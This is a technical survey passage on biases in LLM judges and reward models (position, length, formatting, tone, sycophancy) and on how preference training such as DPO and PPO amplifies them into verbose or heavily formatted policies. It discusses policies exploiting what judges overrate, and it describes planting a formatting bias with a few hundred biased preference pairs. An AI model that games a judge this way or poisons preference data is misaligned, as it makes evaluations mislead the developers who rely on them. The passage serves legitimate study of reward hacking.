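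In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found almost no position bias in five newer judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. Soumik put the same text in both positions, let the judge declare a tie, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the second position from the share for the first. The difference did not exceed 0.04 for any judge. But the smallest judge of known size, Llama, has 70 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about small judges.

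The test is also easy to pass, because a judge can recognize two identical texts and call a tie. Soumik ran a second test on 400 real pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human labels, and recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. For four of the judges, ties rose from 3–4% to 13–21%, so the order still changed roughly one verdict in eight.

GPT-4o's measured position bias depends heavily on the measure used. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two different answers, its May 2024 version had an excess of at least 21 points. Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had an excess of at most 6 points on the same test. Position bias has therefore fallen in recent general-purpose models even by the stricter measure, though the smallest of the five with a published size has 27 billion parameters.

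Small judges still show it clearly. On JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues measured these bias sensitivity rates:

| Judges | Length | Formatting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large or proprietary models with a judging prompt (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Kimi-K2) | 11–31% | 12–22% | 8–25% |
| Small models with a judging prompt (Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B) | 36–41% | 22–42% | 30–46% |
| Small models trained to write judgments (four, 7–13 billion parameters) | 24–74% | 36–62% | 15–32% |
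| Small reward models (seven, 8 billion parameters) | 13–38% | 20–50% | does not apply |

When the better answer came first, Qwen3-8B picked it in 86% of pairs, but 46% of those verdicts flipped when the better answer came second. Size explains only part of this bias. The far larger Kimi-K2 had a flip rate of 25%, but two of the small models trained to judge had rates of about 15%. The test does not detect judges that favor the second answer, as PaLM 2 XS did, because it counts only verdicts that become wrong when the better answer moves from first to second.

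Position bias also depends on the task and the judge's training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested several judges of about 7 to 8 billion parameters with each pair of answers in both orders. RRM-7B, a reward model that compares two answers, was right 75.8% of the time in one order and 29.6% in the other on PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction following. That difference of 46.2 points shrank to 8.2 on ordinary chat. Averaged over both orders, RRM-7B was right about 53% of the time on the instruction test, barely better than guessing, and 78% on chat. Order seems to determine the verdict when the judge cannot tell which answer is better, which fits the earlier calculation in which position mattered less as the quality gap grew.

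Results for two other 7-billion-parameter judges in the comparison changed by only 4.6 and 6.2 points on average across six tests. Those for the most stable judge, which has 8 billion parameters, changed by 1.3 points. Its developers had shuffled the order of the answers while training it. A small judge therefore need not have a strong position bias.

Lukassen and colleagues found more evidence that close verdicts are more likely to flip. They tested eight *typed decision models*, which are mostly language models adapted to return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In most of the tests, 30% of verdicts flipped when the model had given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when it had given more than 0.9. All eight models had a position bias. The largest bias was 24 points, in Tev1, one of two models with 4 billion parameters.

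A judge that scores one answer at a time can still have position bias, favoring a score because of where its description appears in the rubric. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the descriptions of a five-point scale so that each appeared equally often in each position, which means an unbiased judge would choose the score in each position 20% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B chose the score listed first up to 28% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B chose the one listed last up to 31%. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was less biased than either, so the strength of the bias did not follow model size. Reordering the rubric changed which answer ranked first on 15–41% of prompts. The team tested no model below 9 billion parameters.

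### Length

In JudgeBiasBench, small judges are generally easier to mislead with length than large ones, but the ranges overlap. Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically to judge, reversed 74% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer became the longer one. The two reward models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series reversed 12.5% and 15.5%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11.2% and well below o4-mini's 30.5%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the series' low rates to its large, carefully filtered preference data.

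Two reward models can be equally accurate on ordinary pairs but differ in how often length misleads them, so a developer who compares only their accuracy would miss the difference. One of the Skywork models and another reward model, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, were each right on 83% of the original pairs. Length then misled the first on 15.5% of the pairs it had judged correctly and the second on 38.2%.

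These rates may be lower than the true rates for close comparisons because of how the benchmark filtered its pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also prefers longer answers in Soumik's tests, checked the rewritten pairs. The filter dropped any pair where padding or formatting misled Gemini, and only 291 of 500 length pairs remained. The remaining pairs probably differ more in quality than the average pair in a preference dataset.

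*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested fifty open models on pairs in which the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. The models agreed with the human labels on only 48% of these pairs, although the median judge reached 89% on an easier set. Averaging over both orders of the answers lowered agreement to 46%, because position bias had partly masked a preference for longer answers. Always choosing the shorter answer would have matched the labels on 80% of the pairs.

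Many of these judges' internal activations contained the information for a better verdict. A simple classifier trained on those activations agreed with people on 69% of the pairs, even after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. The smallest model in the paper has 0.36 billion parameters, but the main results combine small and large judges, so they do not show whether the smallest judges do worse.

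Judges differ in whether they prefer longer answers. Soumik had a model pad 50 short answers with filler, to nearly three times their length on average. The bias score, the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, close to zero for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time, so even those that favored filler could recognize useful detail.

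By October 2026, some judges penalized padding. All five of the 2026 language-model judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were biased against a better answer when it contained padding, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. The formula for the optimal policy implies that a judge that penalizes length would teach a policy to write too briefly. A developer therefore has to measure whether a particular judge rewards or penalizes length, and these audits didn't measure this for small 2026 judges that write out their verdicts.

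### Formatting and tone

Soumik tested formatting bias by showing judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullets and bold type. The judges saw each pair in both orders to cancel position effects. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, with scores of +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B. GPT-4o scored +0.10.

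Soumik then compared the judges with people on 30 of the pairs. Two annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73–97% of the time. The gap suggests a bias, but the sample is small. Soumik was one of the annotators, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues got a different result when they tested list formatting with a much larger group of 300 people. The audited models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred it too. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any property they tested.

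The subject of the question may explain part of the conflict. In Soumik's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions but had no net preference in creative writing. Lists can make a calculation easier to follow but can spoil a story, so a judge's preference for them is partly reasonable. It becomes a bias when the judge applies it to questions where readers would prefer prose.

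In JudgeBiasBench, formatting also reversed 20–62% of small judges' correct verdicts, compared with 12–22% for large judges. One answer in each pair is known to be better, so a reversal is an error even if readers like the formatting.

Tone can matter even more. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language-model judges were also affected. Some of the rewrites may have made the answers less clear, which would be a good reason to mark them down. To the extent that the effect is a bias, it would push a policy toward a neutral tone, and an audit that checks only for flourishes the judges reward would miss it.

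### From a slight lean in the data to a firm preference in the judge

Bharadwaj and colleagues audited four reward models, with 2, 3, 8 and 27 billion parameters, and three large general-purpose models acting as judges. They tested five properties: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50%, which is worse than chance.

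The large judges had different weaknesses. They chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it at close to the human rate.

The researchers also calculated the correlation between each property and being chosen. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that answers with more of the property tend to be chosen. Averaged over the properties, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so on average people slightly disfavored the properties that the model favored.

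To find the source of these biases, the researchers examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork preference data, on which all four reward models had trained. When only one of two answers was structured, it was labeled the better one 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was labeled better 54.4% of the time. In natural data, technical terms often accompany real expertise, so a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves. In controlled pairs that isolated the jargon, people liked it less than the training labels had suggested.

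Part of the growth from 54.4% to a firm preference comes from how audits count. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a score bonus of about 0.18. If two answers are identical except for the jargon, a reward model with this bonus gives the jargon version a 54% chance of being better but scores it higher every time. An audit that counts which answer scores higher will report a 100% skew.

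The same thing happens in training when a developer uses such a model to label pairs and keeps only the verdicts, as standard DPO does. Every label on an evenly matched pair then favors jargon, so the bias grows before policy training begins. In most real pairs, a difference in quality will outweigh such a small bonus. Graded labels like the 0.6 in the Reddit example would also record how weak the preference is. Bharadwaj and colleagues weakened several of these preferences by retraining the reward models on counterfactual pairs.

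### Fixed texts and a policy that searches

The audits cover the smallest judges poorly. Soumik tested no judge known to be small, and Zhou and colleagues tested none below 7 billion parameters. Bharadwaj and colleagues average the results for their 2- and 3-billion-parameter reward models with those for their 27-billion-parameter one. Tao and Li's 125-million-parameter judge and Xie and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter judge are both well below the sizes for which these audits give separate rates.

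Counting verdicts also misses changes that matter when a judge's score is used as the reward during training. In four of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, including the position test, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts without changing the verdict. An audit of verdicts would record no effect on those prompts, but the reward would still change for a policy trained on the probability.

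A more basic limit is that an audit uses a fixed set of texts, while training pushes the policy toward whatever texts the judge overrates. Suppose padding misleads a judge on 5% of answers. If GRPO samples eight padded answers per prompt, up to about a third of these groups will contain at least one that the judge overrates, and the update will reinforce that answer over the others. The policy can also learn to combine padding with headings and a confident tone, or to use a phrase that no auditor has tried, like the opening phrase that brought $J$ from 0.98 to zero in the earlier example.

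## Verbosity in openly released models and their AI-labeled datasets

Some developers publish versions of a model from before and after preference training, along with the labels they used. Anyone can then count the words in the preferred responses, the rejected responses and the model's own answers, so length is the easiest property to trace from a judge to the model trained on its labels.

### UltraFeedback and its judge

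Much of the evidence comes from UltraFeedback, a dataset of model responses scored by GPT-4. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public collections, which included user conversations with ChatGPT and trick questions that invite a false answer. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 down to open models with 7 billion parameters, and had each one write a response.

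They chose the pool so that a response's style would not indicate its quality. They included several sizes of the same family, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, because models from one family tend to write alike. The same style then appears in both better and worse responses. This precaution works less well for length if the stronger models in a family also write longer responses.

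GPT-4 read each prompt with its four responses and a description of what each score from 1 to 5 meant. It scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave its reasons. A response's rating is the average of these four scores. In a separate step, GPT-4 read each response alone, wrote a critique and gave one overall score. DPO trains on pairs of responses, so developers often use a "binarized" version of the dataset, which has about 61,000 prompts with one preferred and one rejected response each.

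Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three people on 400 pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback. Each judgment was a win, tie or loss, so guessing would produce 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with a given person 59.7% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 55–58% of the time. GPT-4 did worse on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code, where it declared fewer ties than people did and more losses for the policy under test. An expert worked out the correct answers, and verdicts based on those answers closely matched the people's, so most of the error was GPT-4's.

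The overall scores also seem less reliable than the aspect scores. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained partly on the overall scores predicted 62.0% of human choices in comparisons held out from training. When the averaged aspect scores replaced the overall scores, it predicted 65.2%. Cui and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that GPT-4 applied inconsistent standards when it was given the responses one at a time.

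GPT-4 was among the strongest models of 2023, so UltraFeedback does not show directly what a small judge's labels would do. The same mechanism applies, because the formulas for the policy depend on the labels and not on the size of the model that wrote them, but the effect may differ in size. In the audits above, small judges were generally easier to mislead with length, so their labels could favor long responses more strongly. Small judges have also been trained on GPT-4's scores. Cui and colleagues used one such judge, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, to train a policy of the same size.

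### Longer answers from nearly balanced labels

UltraFeedback was the DPO training data for both Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral 7B, and Tülu 2, a family of three models from the Allen Institute for AI. Llama-3-8B-DPO was later trained with Zephyr's recipe on a newer base model (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*).

DPO made Tülu 2 wordier at every size. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the average length of Tülu 2's answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a reference answer. With DPO, the average rose from 204 to 283 words for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 193 to 277 for the 13-billion one and from 184 to 267 for the 70-billion one, an increase of 39–45%. Lu, Li and colleagues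 (2024) repeated the DPO stage for the 13-billion-parameter model in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. The answers grew from 262 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) to 372, close to the 382 of the released version.

The labels' preference for longer responses seems too small to explain so much growth in length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted an average of 198 words in the preferred responses of binarized UltraFeedback and 175 in the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues plotted the length differences within the pairs and called the distribution "almost unbiased".

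These two descriptions are compatible. A gap of 23 words is about 140 characters, and Chen and colleagues compared it with a gap of 1,031 characters in a different set of pairs. Lu and colleagues also extracted 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the shorter response had won, so the longer response won at most about 56% of the time.

Human labels can favor longer responses even more strongly. In LMSYS-Arena, a collection of about 50,000 comparisons in which users chose between two chatbots' answers, preferred responses average 192 words and rejected ones 160. The gap is larger still in GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, at 325 words against 239. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's gap is smaller because GPT-4 scored specific aspects of the content instead of giving a general preference. That may be right, but the two sets also contain different responses. Every AlpacaEval comparison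 includes a GPT-4 answer, which is usually both strong and long.

In UltraFeedback, preferred responses are only 23 words longer than rejected ones, yet Tülu 2's answers grew by about 80 words. Researchers have proposed several causes.

### The tilt in the labels

The gap between preferred and rejected responses does not limit how far a policy can move. As shown earlier, a bonus of $b$ per word lengthens the optimal policy's answers by $bs^2/\beta$ on average, where $s$ is the standard deviation of response length. If the bonus is small, it also makes preferred responses about $bs^2$ words longer than rejected ones. Combining the two gives

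$$\text{growth in mean length} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{length gap in the labels}}{\beta}$$

With a gap of 23 words and $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the predicted growth is 230 words, nearly three times Tülu 2's actual growth. Growth would be smaller if training stopped short of the optimum, or if the starting model's answers varied less in length than those of UltraFeedback's 17 models. If the standard deviation of the starting model's answer lengths were half as large, the prediction would fall to about 58 words.

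The labels' tilt toward longer responses could therefore explain the growth in response length by itself. This tilt is not necessarily an error, because longer responses may have won by being more complete. Even then, DPO can reinforce their length along with their content.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed that DPO can push a model's behavior far beyond its training examples. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which used 5.9 bold headings per answer, to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. Afterwards it used 81.1 headings per answer and made nearly every word a heading. Training with the labels reversed lowered the number from 5.9 to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. Training the model to imitate the three-heading responses lowered it to 4.4.

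DPO therefore learned the direction of the difference within each pair, while imitation moved the model toward the number in the examples. Unlike UltraFeedback's labels, these all favored the same direction. The experiment therefore shows that a large overshoot is possible, but not how large it would be with mixed labels.

### The loss function's sensitivity to length

Lu and colleagues argue that DPO itself adds to the problem. A language model writes one token at a time, so the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward is a sum with one term per token:

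$$\log \rho_\theta(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. If every token contributes 0.02, the total is 6 for a response of 300 tokens and 2 for a response of 100 tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin between them is 0.4, about the same as for a 60–40 preference, even though the contribution per token is the same in both responses.

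Lu and colleagues trained two copies of the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, one on 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the longer response had won and the other on 27,000 in which the shorter response had won. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 before this training. It rose to 51.0 with the pairs won by longer responses and fell to 40.6 with those won by shorter ones. Training on the pairs won by shorter responses also reduced the score on a test of following precise instructions from 37% to 6%. When the researchers trained on those pairs with a modified loss that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses, the model averaged 49.7, the same as before training.

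Although the experiment shows that DPO handles the two kinds of pairs very differently, the loss cannot create a preference for length from balanced labels, at least at the start of training. Every margin is zero at the first step, so swapping the label on a pair exactly reverses its update. If long and short responses each won half of otherwise similar pairs, their effects would cancel. More tokens make an update larger, but the label determines its direction. The loss is therefore more likely to amplify a length bias in the labels than to cause verbosity on its own.

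It is unclear how much the training loss magnifies the tilt toward longer answers. Training on the full dataset lengthened the model's answers from 262 tokens to 372. When the loss compared equal numbers of sampled tokens, answers reached only 339 tokens, a 30% reduction in growth. When it averaged over the tokens, they reached 283, an 81% reduction. Lu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human-labeled data. Sampling tokens cut its average dialogue reply from 250 tokens to 113 but lengthened its Reddit summaries from 54 to 70. Each change to the loss also alters how strongly every preference pair affects the model, so these differences do not measure sensitivity to length alone.

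### Drift beyond the training data

Offline training provides no labels for the new responses that the policy begins to write. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that this lets a preference for length grow unchecked. They trained Pythia 2.8B on the same two kinds of human-labeled data, dialogues and Reddit summaries. The preferred dialogue replies were only 5% longer than the rejected ones, and the preferred summaries 8% longer, but DPO made the policy's answers about twice as long as those in the data. Because people labeled the data, the result also shows that verbosity can arise without an AI judge.

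At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the labels' tilt predicts that lengths will grow by about 50% for the dialogues and 75% for the summaries. Both figures are below the doubling that Park and colleagues observed, so the tilt may not be the only cause. But the formula assumes that lengths are normally distributed. Real lengths have a long upper tail, so the tilt alone should produce more growth than the formula predicts.

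Their main evidence for drift is that length explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward on responses written by the trained policies, but had little or no relation to it on responses in the dataset.

Some of this correlation would appear even without a preference for length. A policy writing an answer tends to choose tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference policy does. The terms in the sum above are then positive on average, so longer answers tend to have larger sums. Consistent with this explanation, the correlation also appeared in policies that Park and colleagues had trained with a penalty on length.

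The answers also grew longer early in training, which does not suggest a slow drift. Within the first tenth of the first pass through the dialogue data, they became almost twice as long as the starting model's, while the distance from the reference policy kept increasing long afterwards. Distance alone does not make answers long. Some policies trained with a length penalty ended up further from the reference policy than policies trained with a larger $\beta$, although their answers were about equally long. The lack of labels for the policy's new answers can explain why nothing stops the growth, but it explains less well why the growth begins.

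### Repeated rounds and the starting model

DPO normally keeps the reference policy fixed. Lu and colleagues also tried updating it during training, so that increases in answer length could build on earlier ones. This lengthened the answers of the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 from 372 tokens to 400, but shortened those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 422 to 403.

Repeated training carries a further risk of verbosity when the model being trained also supplies the labels. Chen and colleagues had Zephyr write 16 answers to each prompt, ranked them by Zephyr's own implicit reward, and paired the highest-ranked answer with the lowest. The higher-ranked answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the lower-ranked ones, roughly seven times the gap in the UltraFeedback labels Zephyr had been trained on.

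As a small judge, Zephyr favored longer answers much more strongly than GPT-4 did. Part of the increase comes from the procedure, because choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers widens any gap in length. A policy's implicit reward also tends to rise with the length of its own answers, which probably widens the gap further. After another round of DPO on these pairs, Zephyr's answers averaged 2,570 characters. The average was 2,109 when Chen and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, set to make winners and losers about equally long. Replacing half of the new pairs with UltraFeedback pairs, without the penalty, did not shorten the answers, which averaged 2,600 characters.

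An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. On 500 pairs of answers from Zephyr, Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. If GPT-4o also prefers longer answers, some of that agreement reflects a shared bias.

How much a model's answers grow depends on the starting model as well as the labels. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 421 tokens per answer before ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback and 422 after it. Lu and colleagues attribute this stability to Meta's earlier use of both RLHF and DPO on the model. The new training may instead have changed the model very little. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval rose only from 22.6% to 23.3%, while that of the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 rose from 5.1% to 10.7%. The two models also differ in size, family and initial length, so it is unclear from this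 comparison which difference kept Llama's length stable.

### Changing only the labeler

None of these results isolates the judge's contribution. DPO on UltraFeedback trains a model with new prompts, new responses and a new loss as well as GPT-4's labels, and training on human labels also produces verbosity.

Statistics about the labels can also be a poor guide to the biases a model learns. Zhang and colleagues tested Zephyr's implicit reward on pairs of responses that differed in only one feature. When that feature was exclamation marks, the reward favored the version with them 72% of the time, although they are slightly more common in UltraFeedback's rejected responses than in its preferred ones.

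Geng and colleagues compared two preference datasets that differed only in their labels. For about 265,000 prompts, they paired an answer from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. One set of labels always preferred the larger model's answer. GPT-4o produced the other set, and it preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs. They then used each dataset to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had not yet had preference training.

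The two policies performed about equally well over 11 benchmarks, averaging 63.4 with the size rule and 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels. But on AlpacaEval, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, which is roughly 33 words, or two fifths of the growth in Tülu 2.

The labels probably caused the extra length, since nothing else differed by design. Geng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's preference for longer responses was responsible, but they did not test this. The size rule, which always preferred the larger model's answer, favored shorter answers on average. The larger model's answers averaged 709 tokens and the smaller model's 777, perhaps because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Even a judge with no length bias could therefore have produced a wordier policy than this rule did, so the extra 200 characters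 do not measure GPT-4o's bias.

The choice between these labelers also affects newer models, since the OLMo 3 data described earlier combined labels from a GPT judge and a size rule.

A strong judge's labels do not always favor longer responses overall. For Tülu 3, released in 2024, GPT-4o scored responses from many strong models to 271,000 prompts, at a cost of about $10,000. The developers of OLMo 2 built their preference data in nearly the same way. Geng and colleagues found that the preferred responses in the Tülu 3 data average 444 tokens and the rejected ones 441. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula would predict growth of only about 26 tokens from this gap.

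Even if a dataset shows no length preference on average, longer responses may tend to win on open-ended questions and shorter ones on mathematics. A policy that can tell the two kinds of question apart may then become wordier on the open-ended ones.

### How much of the measured gain survives length matching

Greater length would matter less if the longer answers were also better. To test whether they were, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers to the AlpacaEval instructions in five length bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. A GPT-4 judge then compared each of Tülu 2's answers with the reference from the same band.

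| Size of Tülu 2 | Standard win rate, before and after DPO | Length-matched win rate, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13 billion | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70 billion | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

Measured in percentage points, 68% of the gain remained after length matching in the smallest model, 79% in the middle one and 84% in the largest. But the two tests started from different win rates, and a gain of the same number of points is a larger improvement when the initial rate is low. Converting the win rates to reward gaps with the Bradley–Terry formula lowers the remaining shares to 53%, 56% and 67%. By either measure, DPO improved the answers in ways other than length that GPT-4 favored.

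Matching controls only for length, and only roughly, because the bands are wide enough for a 390-word answer to be compared with a 210-word reference. A GPT-4 model judged these comparisons, and GPT-4 had also written the training labels. If DPO taught Tülu 2 some other feature that GPT-4 overrates, the length-matched gain would include the effect of that feature.

But some of the gain that matching removes may be real, because longer answers often contain more information. Hu and colleagues found that a GPT-4 answer repeated three times in a row lost to a single copy more often than it won. When they asked GPT-4 for more detailed answers, people preferred those to the originals 62% of the time.

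The *length-controlled win rate* corrects for length by fitting a statistical model to the judge's verdicts and removing the part that the model attributes to differences in length. Lu and colleagues found that DPO raised the ordinary win rate of the released 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 by 6.4 points and its length-controlled win rate by 3.7, so 58% of the gain remained after the correction. When they repeated the DPO stage, 90% remained. Because two similar runs gave such different results, an estimate based on one model is only approximate.

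Length control can also overcorrect. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write concise versions of its answers. People preferred these to the originals only 11% of the time, but their length-controlled win rate was 35%. The concise versions had apparently lost something readers wanted, and the correction discounted much of that loss as an effect of length.

Still, the ordinary and length-controlled win rates can favor different models. Updating the reference policy made the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 wordier. It raised the model's ordinary win rate from 10.7% to 12.2% but lowered its length-controlled rate from 15.0% to 14.2%. Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr further, taking half of the pairs from UltraFeedback. The version without a length penalty had the higher ordinary win rate, 19.1% against 17.7%. The version with the penalty had the higher length-controlled rate, 19.0% against 15.9%, and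 its answers were 29% shorter.

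## Experiments that plant a stylistic bias and follow it into the policy

When Geng and colleagues changed only the labels, the policy trained on GPT-4o's verdicts wrote longer answers. It remained unclear what GPT-4o was rewarding, since a longer answer can win because it is more complete. Planting a bias avoids this ambiguity because researchers choose a property that has no bearing on quality. They add a known preference for that property to the labels or the reward, then compare the resulting policy with one trained without it. They can also vary the strength of the preference, or reverse it and see whether the effect reverses too.

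### A few hundred pairs are enough to bias a reward model

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues planted a preference for bold type and lists. They took 71,600 pairs of UltraFeedback responses whose GPT-4 scores differed by more than one point, and deleted the samples containing the format they were studying. To make the planted pairs, they collected formatted responses from several open models and matched each with an otherwise identical copy without the formatting. The label always favored the formatted version.

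They mixed a few of these pairs into the cleaned data and trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Then they tested it on 200 pairs per format, made the same way. A model with no formatting bias would choose the formatted version half the time.

| Planted pairs as a share of the data | Chooses bold version | Chooses list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
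| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs, the smallest dose was about 100 pairs and the 0.70% dose about 500. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so chance could explain the first change for bold text but not the 20-point jump for lists.

Such a small number of pairs can have this effect because the rest of the data doesn't contradict them. After the cleaning, the planted pairs made up less than 1% of the labels but were the only direct evidence about the format, and no difference in content could explain which response was preferred. In an ordinary dataset, formatted responses also lose some comparisons, so 500 biased pairs would probably have a weaker effect.

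### The unplanted reward model also increased formatting

Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies. In the first experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked the five, and the researchers used offline DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ to train the policy to prefer the highest-ranked answer over the lowest-ranked. They did this with each of four reward models: one without planted pairs, one with a planted preference for bold, one with a planted preference for lists, and one with both.

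The planted preferences reached the policies. The reward model with extra bold pairs produced a stronger shift toward bold, and the one with both kinds of pairs increased both formats more than the unplanted model did. But all four policies, including the one trained with the unplanted reward model, used more bold type and more lists than the starting model. Deleting formatted samples had evidently not made the unplanted reward model neutral. It may have kept a slight preference for bold, as its 57.5% suggests, or the answers it rated highest for their content may have been the ones Llama tended to format. Only the additional increase in the other three policies can therefore count as an effect of planting.

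The starting model already formatted heavily, which also made it poorly suited to showing an increase. Zhang and colleagues measured its formatting in a test without training, where the reward model with both planted preferences picked the best of several answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As the number of candidates grew, the share of chosen answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

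### Online training amplifies the bias further

For the second experiment they switched to Llama-3-8B-SFT, a model with instruction training but no preference training, which almost never used bold type. They trained it in three ways, each using the reward model with both planted biases. Offline DPO used all 60,000 prompts at once. Iterative DPO, an online method, split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and the latest policy wrote new answers for each round. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the reward model scores the policy's new answers throughout training.

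| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold type by about 12, PPO by about 79 and iterative DPO by about 99. For lists, which the model already used often, the factors were only 2.2, 2.4 and 3.4. The difference between offline DPO and PPO on lists could be due to chance.

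After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, the iterative policy was about as biased as the offline policy was after 60,000, so tripling the number of labels on the starting model's answers had added little bias. New answers added much more, probably because each round makes bold type more common and so gives the next round more bold answers to reward. If 0.37% of answers contain bold type, a set of five includes at least one such answer for only about 2% of prompts, and the reward model can't favor bold type on the rest. If 4.2% of answers contain it, a set of five includes at least one for about 19% of prompts.

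The comparison does not isolate this effect, because the online runs also restrained the policy less. Iterative DPO replaced the reference policy after each round, so its penalty covered only the policy's movement since the previous round. PPO started with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, a tenth of the value used for DPO.

It is also unclear how much of the final formatting came from the planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues list two models that other developers had trained online from the same starting point, using ordinary reward models with no planted bias. One used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the planted policies, and the other used lists in 57.4%. The list of final rates lacks the right control, a policy trained online with the unplanted reward model. Natural bias may have been stronger than the planted kind. A reward model trained on preference data from the developers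 of the first model chose the bold version in 95.5% of test pairs, compared with 83% for the doubly planted one.

A developer checking the usual benchmarks would have concluded that the training worked. The length-controlled win rate more than tripled under iterative DPO, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 76.9% to 80.5%. The mathematics score suggests that the policy did improve in some respects. The win rate is harder to interpret because it is based on a GPT-4 model's judgments, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time when the answers were otherwise identical.

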